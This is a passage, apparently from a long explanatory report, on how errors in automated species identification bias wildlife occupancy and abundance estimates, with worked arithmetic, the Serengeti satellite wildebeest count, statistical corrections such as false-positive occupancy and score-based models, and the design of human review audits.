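Results for individual species were less reliable. The experts' labels gave little evidence that Grant's gazelle preferred sites near to or far from settlements and other infrastructure. With many of the classifiers' labels, it appeared to favour sites closer to people, as the similar-looking Thomson's gazelle did. There were ten times as many training images of Thomson's gazelle as of Grant's, and Bevan and colleagues suggest that the software had confused the two. In Nepal, the experts' labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope,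 was more widespread outside the protected land than in the national park, unlike most of the other species. No version of the classifier detected this pattern, so a manager relying on the software would have missed it.

The experts' labels showed that sambar, a large deer, was more widespread inside the national park. The standard classifier missed this pattern, but some of the versions with damaged training data detected it. The researchers found that the damaged versions were labelling more and more other species as sambar, and these false records had probably produced the pattern. A test that checks only whether the automated and expert models reach the same conclusion can therefore miss badly wrong labels.

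Misidentification is most dangerous for a scarce species that shares its habitat with a common look-alike, such as wolves in coyote country. Rarity alone does not explain which species the classifiers got wrong. Grey langurs, a kind of monkey, had only 391 training images, but the classifiers consistently reproduced the experts' result for them. Elephants, which don't look much like anything else in the Maasai Mara, did well with 549 images, while Grant's gazelle did badly with 543.

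Bevan and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the occupancy results, so an agency cannot assume that an accurate classifier will produce accurate occupancy estimates. The tests were fairly easy for the software because they left out species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test images and used photographs from the same cameras for training and testing. Results could be worse for rarer species or new sites.

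### Counting one animal as two

Capture-recapture estimates of abundance are vulnerable to a different mistake, failing to recognise an animal that has appeared before. The simplest version of the method estimates abundance as N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of animals identified in the first and second surveys, and m is the number identified in both. If each survey identifies 50 animals and 25 appear in both, the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 25, or 100. If the person or software comparing the photographs misses five of those matches, m falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 125.

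The opposite mistake is to treat two animals as one. Five false matches would raise m to 30 and lower the estimate to 83. Equal numbers of missed and false matches would cancel out, but there is no reason to expect the numbers to be equal.

A missed match inflates the formula's estimate more when matches are few, as they usually are for scarce and secretive animals. If two surveys each identify 20 animals and four appear in both, the estimate is 100. Missing one match raises it to 133, and missing two raises it to 200.

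Researchers long assumed that identification errors were negligible for animals with distinctive coats. Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020), in *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, tested this on snow leopards, whose spots differ from one animal to the next. They used camera traps to photograph 16 snow leopards in seven European zoos, letting only one into the enclosure at a time so that they knew which it was. They chose 40 sets of photographs, each showing the animal's right side clearly enough to identify it, and blurred the backgrounds. Eight people then sorted the sets by individual animal. Four had experience identifying snow leopards from camera-trap photographs, and three of those had published population estimates based on such work.

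The eight people misclassified 12.5% of the sets on average, and even the experts got about 10% wrong. Most of the mistakes split one animal into two, which adds a "ghost" to the population. These splits were about three times as common as mistakes that merged two animals. The researchers fed each person's results into a capture-recapture model. The model estimated 16.6 animals when every identification was correct, and between 16.1 and 23.9 when it used the eight people's results. The experts' estimates were on average a third too high. The lowest estimate came from the only person who created no ghosts.

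Each ghost inflates the estimate in two ways. It adds an animal to the list, and because cameras have usually recorded that "animal" only once, it makes the whole population look harder to photograph. The model then estimates that the cameras missed more animals. One of the four non-experts created ghosts in only two of the 40 sets and made no other mistakes, but got an estimate of 21.

Field researchers have rules to limit this problem. *Vigorous Dynamics Underlie a Stable Population of the Endangered Snow Leopard* (2014), a study in Mongolia, recorded two images as different animals only if at least three markings differed. It required three similarities to record them as the same animal, and discarded encounters that met neither condition. Such a rule should reduce ghosts, but discarding photographs can also inflate the estimate. In the zoo experiment, the person who discarded the most,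 12 of the 40 sets, created only two ghosts but produced the highest estimate. Removing usable photographs also removes recaptures, which again makes the animals look harder to photograph than they are.

More surveys can reduce the effect. In a simulation based on the Mongolian study, Johansson and colleagues modelled 12 snow leopards with 16 opportunities to photograph each one. If people mistook 10% of the sightings for new animals, the estimate was on average 25% too high, and in some runs it was more than double the true number.

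The zoo experiment shows that experience and distinctive markings are not enough to make the error negligible, but it does not show that every snow leopard estimate is a third too high. People working in the field can see the background and know where each camera stood, which helps them rule out some matches. Many field studies also use models that take the location of each sighting into account, and the experiment did not test these.

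These were human errors, but software that matches individuals can make the same ones. *A long-term photographic dataset for individual identification of the Balearic wall lizard* describes a typical arrangement, in which a program compares the scales on a lizard's underside with a library of earlier photographs and ranks the likeliest matches. A person inspects the top candidates, and if none fits, the lizard gets a new identity. A lizard already in the library will therefore get a second identity if the program ranks its true match too low for the person to see.

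Lowering the program's threshold for a match would reduce ghosts (known animals counted as new) but increase false matches, which become more likely as the library grows. Suppose a fully automatic system has a 0.1% chance of confusing any two different animals. With 50 animals in the library, a new animal has about a 5% chance of being mistaken for one of them. With 1,000, the chance is 63%. Because a false match counts two animals as one, the same system could overcount a small population and undercount a large one.

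Individual animals are also harder to identify when more time passes between photographs. Capture-recapture requires matching animals over weeks or years, during which they grow, moult and acquire scars. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of whether automated identification stays stable across recording sessions, notes that early systems suited only short experiments with small numbers of animals.

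### Errors that change from one survey to the next

A steady error leaves the trend intact. A false trend appears when the error changes.

Suppose a population stays at 1,000 animals. One year the software finds 80% of them and counts 800. The next year the agency installs a better version that finds 90%, and the count rises by 12.5% to 900 even though the population has not changed. If the population had instead fallen to 890, the new version would have counted 801, and the decline would not have shown in the counts.

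Better software can also make a species appear to decline. In the earlier example of 200 sites, a 1% chance of a false record in each survey raised apparent occupancy from 10% to 26%. If an update cut that chance to 0.2%, only about seven empty sites would get a false record, and apparent occupancy would be 14%. An agency comparing the years before and after the update would conclude that the species had disappeared from almost half of its sites, even though true occupancy had stayed at 10%.

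Changes of this kind are routine. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* describes a Tasmanian project that tested different species identifiers, built its own review process and changed the way it collected data over four years. The British Bat Survey adds verified calls to its training data, which should improve the software but may also change its error rate. An agency that has kept its original images or recordings can run them all through the same version of the software, but it cannot do this for any year in which people counted directly from an aircraft.

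The same problem arises when software replaces an older method. *Towards a standardized framework for AI-assisted, image-based monitoring of nocturnal insects* warns against comparing raw counts from automated cameras directly with those from moth traps.

Changes in animals' behaviour can alter counts even if the software stays the same. At Doñana, both classifiers did worse at night, when a larger share of the images they labelled empty were not empty. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* points out that many mammals are becoming more nocturnal to avoid people. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of a species' appearances by day and 70% at night. If half of the appearances are at night, it finds 80% overall. If disturbance raises that share to four-fifths, it finds 74%, and the number of records falls by 7.5% with no change in the population. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence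 that the disturbance had reduced the number of animals.

Habitat can have a similar effect. If cameras detect 90% of deer in open country and 60% in woodland, the same number of deer will look 50% more abundant in the open. As trees grow back over the years, the count will fall even if the number of deer stays the same.

### The Serengeti wildebeest count

A satellite survey of the Serengeti shows how hard it can be to tell a recognition error from a mistake about what the survey covered. For decades, aerial surveys have put the number of migrating wildebeest in Kenya and Tanzania at about 1.3 million. Duporge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers*, used two different programs to count them in satellite images where each animal was only 6 to 12 pixels in size. The August 2022 images covered 4,458 square kilometres,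 and the programs counted 324,202 and 337,926 animals. The August 2023 images covered 4,047 square kilometres, and the counts were 502,917 and 533,137.

The University of Oxford's *AI satellite survey challenges long-standing estimates of Serengeti wildebeest numbers* reported fewer than 600,000 wildebeest, less than half the previous estimate. Duporge was more careful in an interview for Mongabay's *Scientists rethink Serengeti migration numbers with satellite AI tools* (2025), saying the team was asking why the methods gave such different results, not claiming that 700,000 animals had died or gone missing.

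Labelling errors are an unlikely explanation. In 2023 the first program had a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 83.8%. It missed about 16% of the wildebeest, but about 17% of the objects it counted were something else, so the two errors almost cancelled out. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the count to the true number, which was 1.007. For the second program the ratio was about 1.08, so its count was about 8% too high. If these rates held across all the images, both programs' counts imply that about 500,000 animals were visible in them.

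These rates come from comparing the software with human labels on the same kind of image, so they don't capture errors caused by details that people couldn't see either. Zebras and perhaps eland look like wildebeest at this resolution, which would make the count too high. Trees hide some animals, which would make the count too low, but Duporge and colleagues thought it unlikely that trees hid half a million.

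The larger uncertainty is how many wildebeest were outside the images. The 2023 aerial survey took place in the southern Serengeti after the calving season, when the herds gather there, while the satellite images showed the north of the ecosystem in August. Duporge and colleagues calculated that if wildebeest were as dense across 10,000 square kilometres as they were in the 4,047 imaged, the total would be close to 1.3 million. They originally argued that most of the herd was inside the imaged area, partly because 48 females with GPS collars were there and only two were outside.

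In December 2025 the journal published a correction to the paper, deleting the sentence about the collars. According to the correction, the count covered only the animals visible in the surveyed area, the herd extended beyond that area, and "no inference can be made about the accuracy of previous estimates". The survey is therefore no longer evidence that the aerial figure is too high, nor is it evidence that the figure is right.

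Comparing the two programs could not have revealed this problem. Their counts differed by only 4% in 2022 and 6% in 2023, but both programs used the same images, so neither could count animals that were not in them.

An agency could also mistake the difference between the two years' counts for rapid population growth. The count rose by 55% according to one program and 58% according to the other. A wildebeest cow normally has one calf a year, so births alone could not have produced this increase. The more likely explanation is that more of the herd was in the imaged area in late August 2023 than in early August 2022.

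Duporge and colleagues recommend surveying the same area by satellite and aircraft at the same time, to measure the errors of both methods. Duporge told Mongabay that they might have to test this on another species, probably rhinos, because of difficulties getting permits. That would help with counting rhinos, but rhinos are large and live alone or in small groups, so the results would be of little use for judging how well either method counts wildebeest packed into a herd of thousands.

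## Whether statistics can correct the errors and report what remains

An agency that knows how often its software makes each kind of mistake can correct a total without finding the individual mistakes. Such corrections work well when the error rates were measured on the same kind of data, but can go badly wrong when the rates come from a different kind. Nearly all of them correct only recognition errors, so they don't fix a wrong assumption in the population model, such as how much ground each camera covers.

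### Correcting a simple total

The images that software flags as "wolf" include the real wolves it recognises and the other images it mistakes for wolves. How many mistakes there are depends on the false-positive rate, the share of wolf-free images that the software labels as wolves. The flagged share of all images therefore equals recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share). Rearranging this gives the simplest correction:

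true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the software flags 300 of 10,000 images, or 3%, as showing wolves. If its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the true share is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 2.25%, which is about 225 images. About 98 of the flagged images are mistakes, and the software has missed about 22 images that do show wolves.

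If the false-positive rate at a new site is 2% and recall is unchanged, the same 300 flagged images imply only about 114 real wolf images. An agency that kept using the old rate would report nearly twice the correct number. At a rate of 3% the formula gives an estimate of zero, and above that the estimate is negative. An error in recall changes the result much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the original estimate would rise from 225 to 253.

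The false-positive rate can double without any change in the software. Suppose 5% of the images at the first site show coyotes, and the software mistakes one coyote image in five for a wolf. That alone produces a false-positive rate of about 1%. At a site where 10% of the images show coyotes, the rate will be about 2%. An agency therefore has to measure the error rates at the site where it makes the estimate.

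Even an error rate measured at the site is uncertain. If a person checks 1,000 wolf-free images from the site and finds that the software labelled ten of them "wolf", the best estimate of the rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected total could then be between about 135 and 280.

*Avoiding confusion* (Spence, Barry and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to several categories at once. It uses a confusion matrix, a table that shows how the software labelled test images that people had already identified. The model estimates the true counts that best explain both the software's counts and the matrix. Users can choose how they expect the true counts to vary, for example whether the animals are scattered at random or clustered.

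Barry (2025), in a blog post also called *Avoiding Confusion*, gives figures for software that sorts images of particles in seawater. The software recognised 909 of 955 copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, but also labelled 71 of 4,122 pieces of detritus (1.7%) as copepods. At these error rates, if a water sample contained 100 copepods and 10,000 pieces of detritus, the software would count about 267 copepods, most of which would be detritus.

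A confusion matrix partly solves the coyote problem because it has a separate error rate for each species. If the new site has twice as many coyotes, the model predicts that twice as many will be mistaken for wolves. The model still assumes that the chance of mistaking a coyote for a wolf is the same everywhere, though fog, darkness or a different camera could change it. Adjei, Finstad and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling heterogeneity in the classification process in multi‐species distribution models*, point out that earlier corrections for misidentified species assumed constant rates throughout a study and argue that modelling the variation can improve predictions.

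More categories also require more testing. Barry's team plans to adapt the method to drone images of beach litter, with up to 80 categories. A matrix of that size contains 6,320 separate error rates, and any rare category will have few test images for measuring its error rates.

### Occupancy models that allow false records

A standard occupancy model treats any site with a record as occupied, which is how a few false records can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare species. Newer models allow for the possibility that a record is false. Monchy describes a version with four quantities:

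- ψ, the chance that the species lives at a site;
- p, the chance that a camera or recorder picks it up during a visit to an occupied site;
- r, the software's recall, or the chance that it recognises the species in what the sensor picked up;
- f, the chance that the software reports the species during a visit when the sensor did not pick it up.

A "visit" here can be a day or week of automatic recording. At an empty site, the chance of a record on each visit is f. At an occupied site it is a = p × r + (1 − p) × f, because a record can be real or false. For a site with records on k of its n visits, the likelihood, meaning the probability of that particular pattern of records, is:

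ψ × aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − ψ) × fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part before the plus sign covers the case where the species lives at the site, and the part after it covers the case where it does not. The computer multiplies the likelihoods of all the sites and searches for the values of ψ, p, r and f that maximize the product.

Monchy ran simulations with values based on a study of lynx in France: ψ = 0.8, p = 0.5, r = 0.9 and f = 0.3. With these values, the chance of a record on each visit is 60% at an occupied site and 30% at an empty one. Suppose a site has three visits and a record only on the second. The likelihood of this result is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.077 + 0.029. The chance that lynx live there is therefore 0.077 ÷ 0.106, or about 72%, whereas a standard model would give 100%. The 72% is lower than the 80% for a site about which nothing is known, because one record in three visits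 is closer to what an empty site would produce.

In Monchy's simulations of 30 sites with 36 visits each, the standard model's estimates of lynx occupancy averaged 100% of sites, when the true figure was 80%. The model that allowed for false records did much better, but it needed a lot of data. The standard deviation of its occupancy estimates was 22 percentage points with 12 visits per site and 8 points with 36.

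Two different explanations can fit the same records exactly as well. In one, lynx occupy 80% of sites (ψ = 0.8), and the chance of a record is 60% at occupied sites and 30% at empty ones. In the other, lynx occupy only 20% of sites, and the chance of a record is 30% at occupied sites and 60% at empty ones. Going from one to the other swaps the two terms of the likelihood but leaves their sum unchanged for every possible pattern of records. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore cannot show whether lynx are common and recorded more often where they live, or scarce and recorded more often where they are absent.

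The usual solution is to require that records be more frequent at occupied sites than at empty ones. This is normally reasonable, but it could fail for a scarce species with a common look-alike. If valleys with many coyotes produce more "wolf" labels than valleys with a few wolves, the model may classify the coyote valleys as the ones occupied by wolves.

Verified records are a safer way to break the tie. If an expert confirms even one wolf at a site, the site is occupied, and the model can use the site's other records to estimate how often the software reports wolves where they live. Some models accept both confirmed and uncertain records, while others analyse a set of verified records alongside the software's unchecked labels.

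**Separating sensor misses from software misses.** Monchy's main proposal addresses a different case in which two explanations fit the data equally well. The records show how often occupied sites produce a record, but not whether the sensor or the software missed the animal when there is none. In one simulated dataset, a camera that photographed lynx on 50% of visits with software that recognised 93% of them fitted exactly as well as a camera that photographed lynx on 90% of visits with software that recognised 66%. Estimated occupancy was 74% under both explanations.

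Monchy breaks this tie with an informative prior, which is a starting assumption about plausible values based on outside knowledge, such as the recall a classifier achieved in published tests. Without that knowledge, the estimated chance of detection was on average 13 percentage points too high, compared with 2 points too low under a narrow prior centred on the true recall. Estimates of occupancy hardly changed. Monchy therefore recommends informative priors when the chance of detection matters, but says that people interested only in occupancy can do without them.

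A reviewer of the paper for the review service PCI Ecology said many readers would ask how much bias an inappropriate prior would cause. The formula partly answers this. Suppose the prior puts recall at 90% but recall at this site is really 60%, with the other values as before. The model will then estimate that cameras photograph lynx on 25% of visits when the true figure is 50%, but its occupancy estimate will be unaffected. A manager might buy more cameras even though the problem is in the software. A wrong prior for the false-positive rate could do more harm, because that rate determines how many sites with only one or two records the model treats as empty.

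Monchy expects classifiers to perform consistently enough on new data for published test results to serve as priors. This is doubtful, because other studies have found that accuracy differs between species, between habitats, and between day and night.

These models can change the conclusions of a real study. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* estimated where wolves lived from public reports rather than a classifier's output, but people also mistake other animals for wolves. The standard model estimated that wolves occupied nearly all of the good and medium-quality habitat and were spreading rapidly through the poor habitat, which made up most of the study area. The model that allowed for false reports also estimated high occupancy in the better habitat, but 4% or less in the poor habitat. It fitted the data far better. The two models differed by 443 in AIC, a score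 that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and statisticians usually treat a difference of ten as decisive.

Models that allow for false records sometimes fail. *Mislabeled and Misunderstood* (2026), a study of five large mammals in India's Deccan Peninsula, tried such models, but the calculations did not settle on reliable values. The researchers instead used a standard model and treated every uncertain record as if nobody had seen the animal. This discards real sightings to keep false records out.

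### Using the scores instead of a threshold

All of these models start from yes-or-no labels, which discard information. With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both become "yes" and a score of 0.79 becomes "no". Score-based models use the scores themselves. They assume that scores for records with the species follow one bell curve and scores for records without it follow another, centred on a lower score. A score where the curves overlap counts as weak evidence, and a score far above the overlap counts as strong evidence that the species is present.

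Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025), in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, built a model of this kind that needs no human labels. They tested it on simulated surveys of 50 sites, varying how much the curves overlapped and how common false positives were. The model's 95% intervals, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained the true occupancy probabilities between 84% and 94% of the time in three of the four settings and 45% of the time in the fourth. The standard model's intervals, using the best possible threshold, contained them less than 5% of the time in every setting.

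The score-based model also failed to produce an estimate in 10–30% of the simulations, but users can see when this happens. The standard model nearly always produced an estimate, but its intervals nearly always missed the true value.

Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, combine confidence scores from software with human labels to study the health of white-tailed deer in North Carolina. People can judge a deer's health from photographs on a scale from 1 (bony) to 5 (plump). For each of 104,464 images, the software gave five confidence scores, one for each point on the scale. This took about 40 minutes, whereas people would have needed more than five months. People had labelled only 92 of the images.

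The model treats each deer's true condition as unknown. It estimates what the software's five scores usually look like for deer in each condition, and how often each human labeller is wrong. It estimates how well a confidence score of, say, 0.7 indicates a deer's condition at the same time as how condition varies with habitat, so uncertainty about the scores carries through to the final result.

Cohen and colleagues compared this model with common shortcuts on 100 simulated datasets. For real habitat effects, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value 90–99% of the time, compared with 71–92% for methods that discarded images below a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. When the analysis kept only the software's top-ranked label for each image, raising the threshold from 75% to 99% cut the chance of detecting one of the weaker effects from 74% to 60%,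 because so little data remained.

In the real deer data, discarding images below 90% confidence removed 30% of the photo sequences. The simpler analysis of the remaining sequences showed no clear link between the deer's condition and green, open habitat. The full model showed a link, which the researchers had expected because such habitat provides plenty of food.

However, the human labels added little in the simulations. A version of the model that used only the software's scores did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from keeping all the scores. The simulated software gave the right answer 60% confidence on average and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. Real species-identification software tends to confuse particular look-alikes, so human labels may matter more there. Cohen and colleagues have not yet extended the method to estimating occupancy or abundance, and they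 expect closely related species to make this harder.

### Choosing which records people should check

If people can check only a few hundred records, the choice of records matters. The obvious options are to check a random sample, the highest scores or the most doubtful ones. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, propose a different rule: check the records whose labels would most reduce uncertainty about the ecological question. Their method, called ACORN, works in a loop:

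1. It fits the two bell curves to the software's scores, using whatever human labels are available.
2. It converts each score into evidence for or against the species and feeds this into an occupancy model. A high score makes it more likely that the site is occupied but does not prove it.
3. For each unchecked record, it calculates how much an expert's answer would be likely to reduce uncertainty about which sites are occupied and how habitat affects the species.
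4. An expert checks the most useful batch, and ACORN starts again with the new labels.

A doubtful photograph from a site where an expert has already confirmed a jaguar is hardly worth checking, since the site is occupied either way. A fairly clear photograph from a site with no confirmed jaguar could settle whether the site is occupied. Checking stops when no remaining record is likely to help much, or when new labels change the results by less than a limit that users choose.

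Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN on sound recordings of 50 bird species in eastern North America and on camera-trap images of 25 species from around the world. Experts had already labelled everything, so the researchers could reveal the labels a few at a time and see how quickly each method approached the result of a standard occupancy model fitted to all of them. For the birds, they counted how many recordings an expert had to check before the estimated chances of occupancy were, on average, within 10 percentage points of that result. For the camera traps the target was 5 points, and each check covered a day of images from one camera. The medians were:

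| Records chosen for checking | Bird recordings | Camera-trap days |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 305 | 375 |
| Highest scores first | 130 | 125 |
| By ACORN | 35 | 50 |

All three rows use the same score-based model, so the differences come only from the choice of records. On every measure of agreement, ACORN needed no more than 60 bird recordings for a typical species. That takes an expert about 10 hours, compared with 217 hours to listen to everything.

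ACORN saves the most time for an agency interested in only a few species, because it handles them one at a time. At 10 hours each, 50 species would take 500 hours, while an expert who could note every species in a single pass would finish all the recordings in 217 hours. ACORN's advantage over checking the highest scores first also shrinks as people check more records, and it averaged only about one percentage point of agreement over the whole process.

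More seriously for conservation, Haucke and colleagues tested only the most common species in each collection, because the others are hard to model even with complete labels. Their accuracy target would also be too loose for a rare species. If an animal lives at 10% of sites, an estimate of zero would still be within 10 percentage points on average.

The bell curves do not always fit, either. For most species, records labelled as lacking the animal got higher scores at sites where it lived than at sites where it apparently did not. Some of these records did contain the animal. Experts had labelled one image as showing only a plains zebra, but the software had correctly given a high score to impala as well. The classifier may also have learned to associate certain backgrounds with certain species. ACORN limits the damage by fitting the curves separately from the occupancy model, so that an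 error in one cannot keep reinforcing an error in the other. In simulations where scores changed with habitat, this separation gave better estimates of the effect of habitat but worse predictions for individual sites.

### What an uncertainty interval should include

Even a good correction leaves doubt about the answer, and the published interval should show how much. The doubt has four main sources:

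| Source | Example | How to include it | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Cameras covered 100 sites, not the whole region | Standard statistics | Included |
| Detection | Some animals never triggered a camera | Repeated surveys or recaptures | Included in occupancy and capture-recapture models, but not in raw counts |
| Classification | Some labels are wrong, and the error rates are uncertain | Analyse the labels and test results together | Often left out |
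| Structural | The model's assumptions may be wrong | Compare different models and test them on independent data | Usually left out |

Suppose a survey estimates occupancy at 60%. Sampling makes this uncertain by 10 percentage points either way, detection by 8 and classification by 12. If these errors are unrelated, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An interval that covers sampling and detection runs from about 47% to 73%. Adding classification widens it to between 42% and 78%. The difference matters most to an agency that bases decisions on the lower end of the interval.

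Most population models leave out classification error by assuming that the labels are correct, so their intervals can be in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Correcting the estimate with a fixed error rate moves the interval but leaves it too narrow. In the earlier example, this correction would treat the 1% false-positive rate as exact, although the test results were consistent with rates from 0.5% to 1.8%. A simple remedy is to repeat the correction thousands of times with different plausible error rates and report the spread of the results. The model by Cohen and colleagues avoids this extra step by estimating everything together.

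Structural uncertainty is harder to express as a number, but comparing several models on the same data can show how large it is. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) did this in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, using recordings of black howler monkeys from 58 sites in Belize. They checked more than 4,000 short clips and confirmed howler monkeys at 32 sites (55%). They then ran different models on the output of the same classifier, in some cases adding ten human-checked clips per site. These clips were either chosen at random or made up of the highest-scoring clip from each of ten days.

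| Model | Clips people checked | Estimated occupancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Highest-scoring | 57% | 39–73% |
| Standard | Random | 26% | 9–54% |
| Allows false records, using yes-or-no labels | None | 56% | 42–69% |
| Allows false records, using the number of detections | None | 30% | 19–42% |
| Allows false records, using scores | None | 72% | 60–83% |
| Allows false records, using scores | Highest-scoring | 53% | 39–66% |

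The interval from the model that used the number of detections ends at 42%, and the one from the score-based model without human checks begins at 60%. Both models allow for false records, but their intervals do not overlap, so they cannot both be right, and both miss the researchers' best estimate. An agency that ran only one of the models could not have seen this problem from its interval.

Smaller choices also had large effects. The model that used yes-or-no labels stayed within 14 percentage points of the best estimate at thresholds above 0.25, but was off by as much as 45 points at lower ones. At a very low threshold, a related model that separates certain from uncertain records gave estimates of 97% with the highest-scoring clips and 16% with random ones. Finding the best settings required the extra checking.

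The standard model with ten high-scoring clips per site did as well as any of the complicated models, and checking those clips took 15 minutes in total. Katsis and colleagues caution that howler monkeys are loud and call often, and that their classifier recognised the calls well. For a quiet or rare animal, ten clips might well contain no calls.

An agency can show structural uncertainty by publishing the results of several reasonable models, as Montana did with its two wolf estimates. But the Belize models that allowed for false records all assumed the same false-positive rate at every site, so comparing them could not test that assumption.

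### Whether a correction can be trusted without a check

Treves and Santiago-Ávila want outsiders to verify population models before an agency loosens protection, and one could demand the same of statistical corrections. A correction depends on assumed error rates, bell-shaped distributions and priors, any of which may be wrong at a new site. Hunters, farmers and wildlife advocates will find it harder to spot mistakes in a more complicated correction. Simulations provide only limited evidence that a correction works, because researchers usually generate the data using the same assumptions they built into the model.

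Ogawa and colleagues' field test supports this objection. They used their model to map five farmland birds in eastern Germany from 49 sound recorders. The model passed a statistical test of fit to the recordings for all five species, while the standard model failed for all five. But it was no better than the standard model at predicting where ornithologists had found the birds in walking surveys of the same area. Its predictions were poor for the tree sparrow, perhaps because the software confused that species with the similar-sounding house sparrow. A model can fit its data well even when the data contain the same mistake throughout. The walking surveys were an imperfect standard, though, since people miss birds too.

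The statisticians' best reply is that leaving the errors uncorrected also requires an assumption. Monchy's formula reduces to the standard occupancy model when recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero. Anyone who uses the standard model with unchecked labels is therefore assuming those rates, which are almost certainly wrong. With a correction, the assumptions are at least explicit, so critics can see and change them.

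Statisticians can also test how much each assumption matters. Northrup and Gerber (2018), in *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models*, recommend rerunning the analysis with different priors, because some that appear neutral can influence the result. For example, occupancy models often work with the logarithm of the odds. A seemingly neutral prior on that scale, a very wide bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, implies about a 65% chance that occupancy is either below 1% or above 99%.

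This reply is a good reason to prefer a corrected estimate to an uncorrected one, but it does not show that the corrected estimate is accurate enough to set a quota. Rerunning the analysis can reveal that the answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate, but someone still has to look at local images to measure that rate. In addition, most of these methods estimate occupancy, while quotas usually depend on abundance. Haucke and colleagues write that future work could extend ACORN to other uses, including abundance and capture-recapture.

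Ogawa and colleagues verified only a limited number of clips. They say the next step for their model is to have experts examine every clip in each hour of recording and compare the results.

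## What human review and independent validation catch

An agency with millions of images can check only a small share of them, and its choice of images determines which mistakes reviewers can find. The agency also needs independent validation to test the population model.

### Which mistakes each kind of review finds

Suppose a project has a million images, 5,000 of which show a wolf. The software labels 5,000 images "wolf" and is right about 4,000 of them. It has given the other 1,000 wolf images some other label, and 600 of these are among the 20,000 images that it labelled "coyote". The table compares four kinds of review, assuming that the reviewers make no mistakes:

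| What people check | Images checked | False "wolf" labels removed | Missed wolf images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every image labelled "wolf" | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A random sample of all images | 5,000 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Every image labelled "wolf" or "coyote" | 25,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Checking every "wolf" label removes all the false positives with a two-hundredth of the work of a full check. But it cannot find any of the missed wolves, because nobody opens the images they are in. The project could truthfully report that experts had verified every wolf record, even though a fifth of the wolf images were missing. Reviewing only "wolf" labels above a high confidence score and discarding the rest would save time, but the project would miss more of the real wolves.

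Reviewing the random sample corrects very few errors, but it is the only low-effort option in the table that measures both kinds of error across the whole collection. Five missed wolves in 5,000 images imply about 1,000 in the full million, with a 95% interval of roughly 300 to 2,300. The project can use that rate in a statistical correction.

Having an expert check a rare species together with its look-alikes finds more of the missed animals, if the project knows which species the software confuses. This check would still miss 400 wolf images with labels such as "deer" or "blank". A project can therefore combine it with a random sample of everything else. Methods such as ACORN choose the records to check more efficiently, but they rely on a model to identify which ones matter.

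### What a clean audit can rule out

An audit that finds no mistakes can still leave many undetected. Suppose the software has rejected 10 million images as not showing a wolf, and a reviewer checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no wolves. If a share p of the rejected images contained wolves, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the audit rules out only shares above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 0.1%, the rejected images would include 10,000 pictures of wolves.

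How much those 10,000 images matter depends on how many the software found. If it correctly labelled 200,000 wolf images, it missed at most about 5% of all wolf images. If it correctly labelled only 2,000, it could have missed about 83%. The same clean audit is therefore much weaker evidence that the software finds most images of a rare species than of a common one.

When an audit finds nothing, dividing three by the number of images checked closely approximates the upper limit. To lower the limit from 10,000 missed images to 100, the reviewer would have to check about 300,000 images and find no wolves. Finding a single wolf among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 16,000.

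Reviewing the images most likely to contain missed wolves takes less work. If 100,000 of the rejected images are labeled "coyote" or "dog", finding no wolves in a sample of 3,000 of them limits the number missed in that group to about 100. The other 9.9 million images still need their own sample.

These limits assume that the reviewer picks images independently and recognises every wolf. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so checking 1,000 bursts of three images may provide little more evidence than checking 1,000 single images. The limit would then rise to about 0.3%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the wolves that the software missed, the limit for the original audit rises from 10,000 images to 12,500.

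### Reviewers' own mistakes

Even experts mislabel animals, as the Doñana and snow leopard studies showed. Volunteers do too, and their mistakes can systematically favour one species over another. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteers' labels with an expert's, using camera-trap images from Laikipia County in Kenya that 8,290 volunteers had helped to label. The volunteers tended to mistake Grévy's zebras for the more common plains zebras, and helmeted guineafowl for the more common vulturine guineafowl, but not the other way round, which makes the rarer species in each pair look scarcer than it is.

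Software can make the same mistakes. When Hockerts and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of images of each species, the models mistook each of the two zebra species for the other about equally often, and did the same with the two guineafowl species. When they used all the available images, the models tended to mistake the rarer species for the more common one. One of these larger training sets had 44,622 images of impala but only about 2% as many of warthogs.

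When a project sends an image to an expert only if the software and the volunteers disagree, the expert never sees images to which both give the same wrong label. Suppose each mislabels 10% of Grévy's zebras. Both will mislabel only 1% of the zebras if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they make the same mistakes on the same images.

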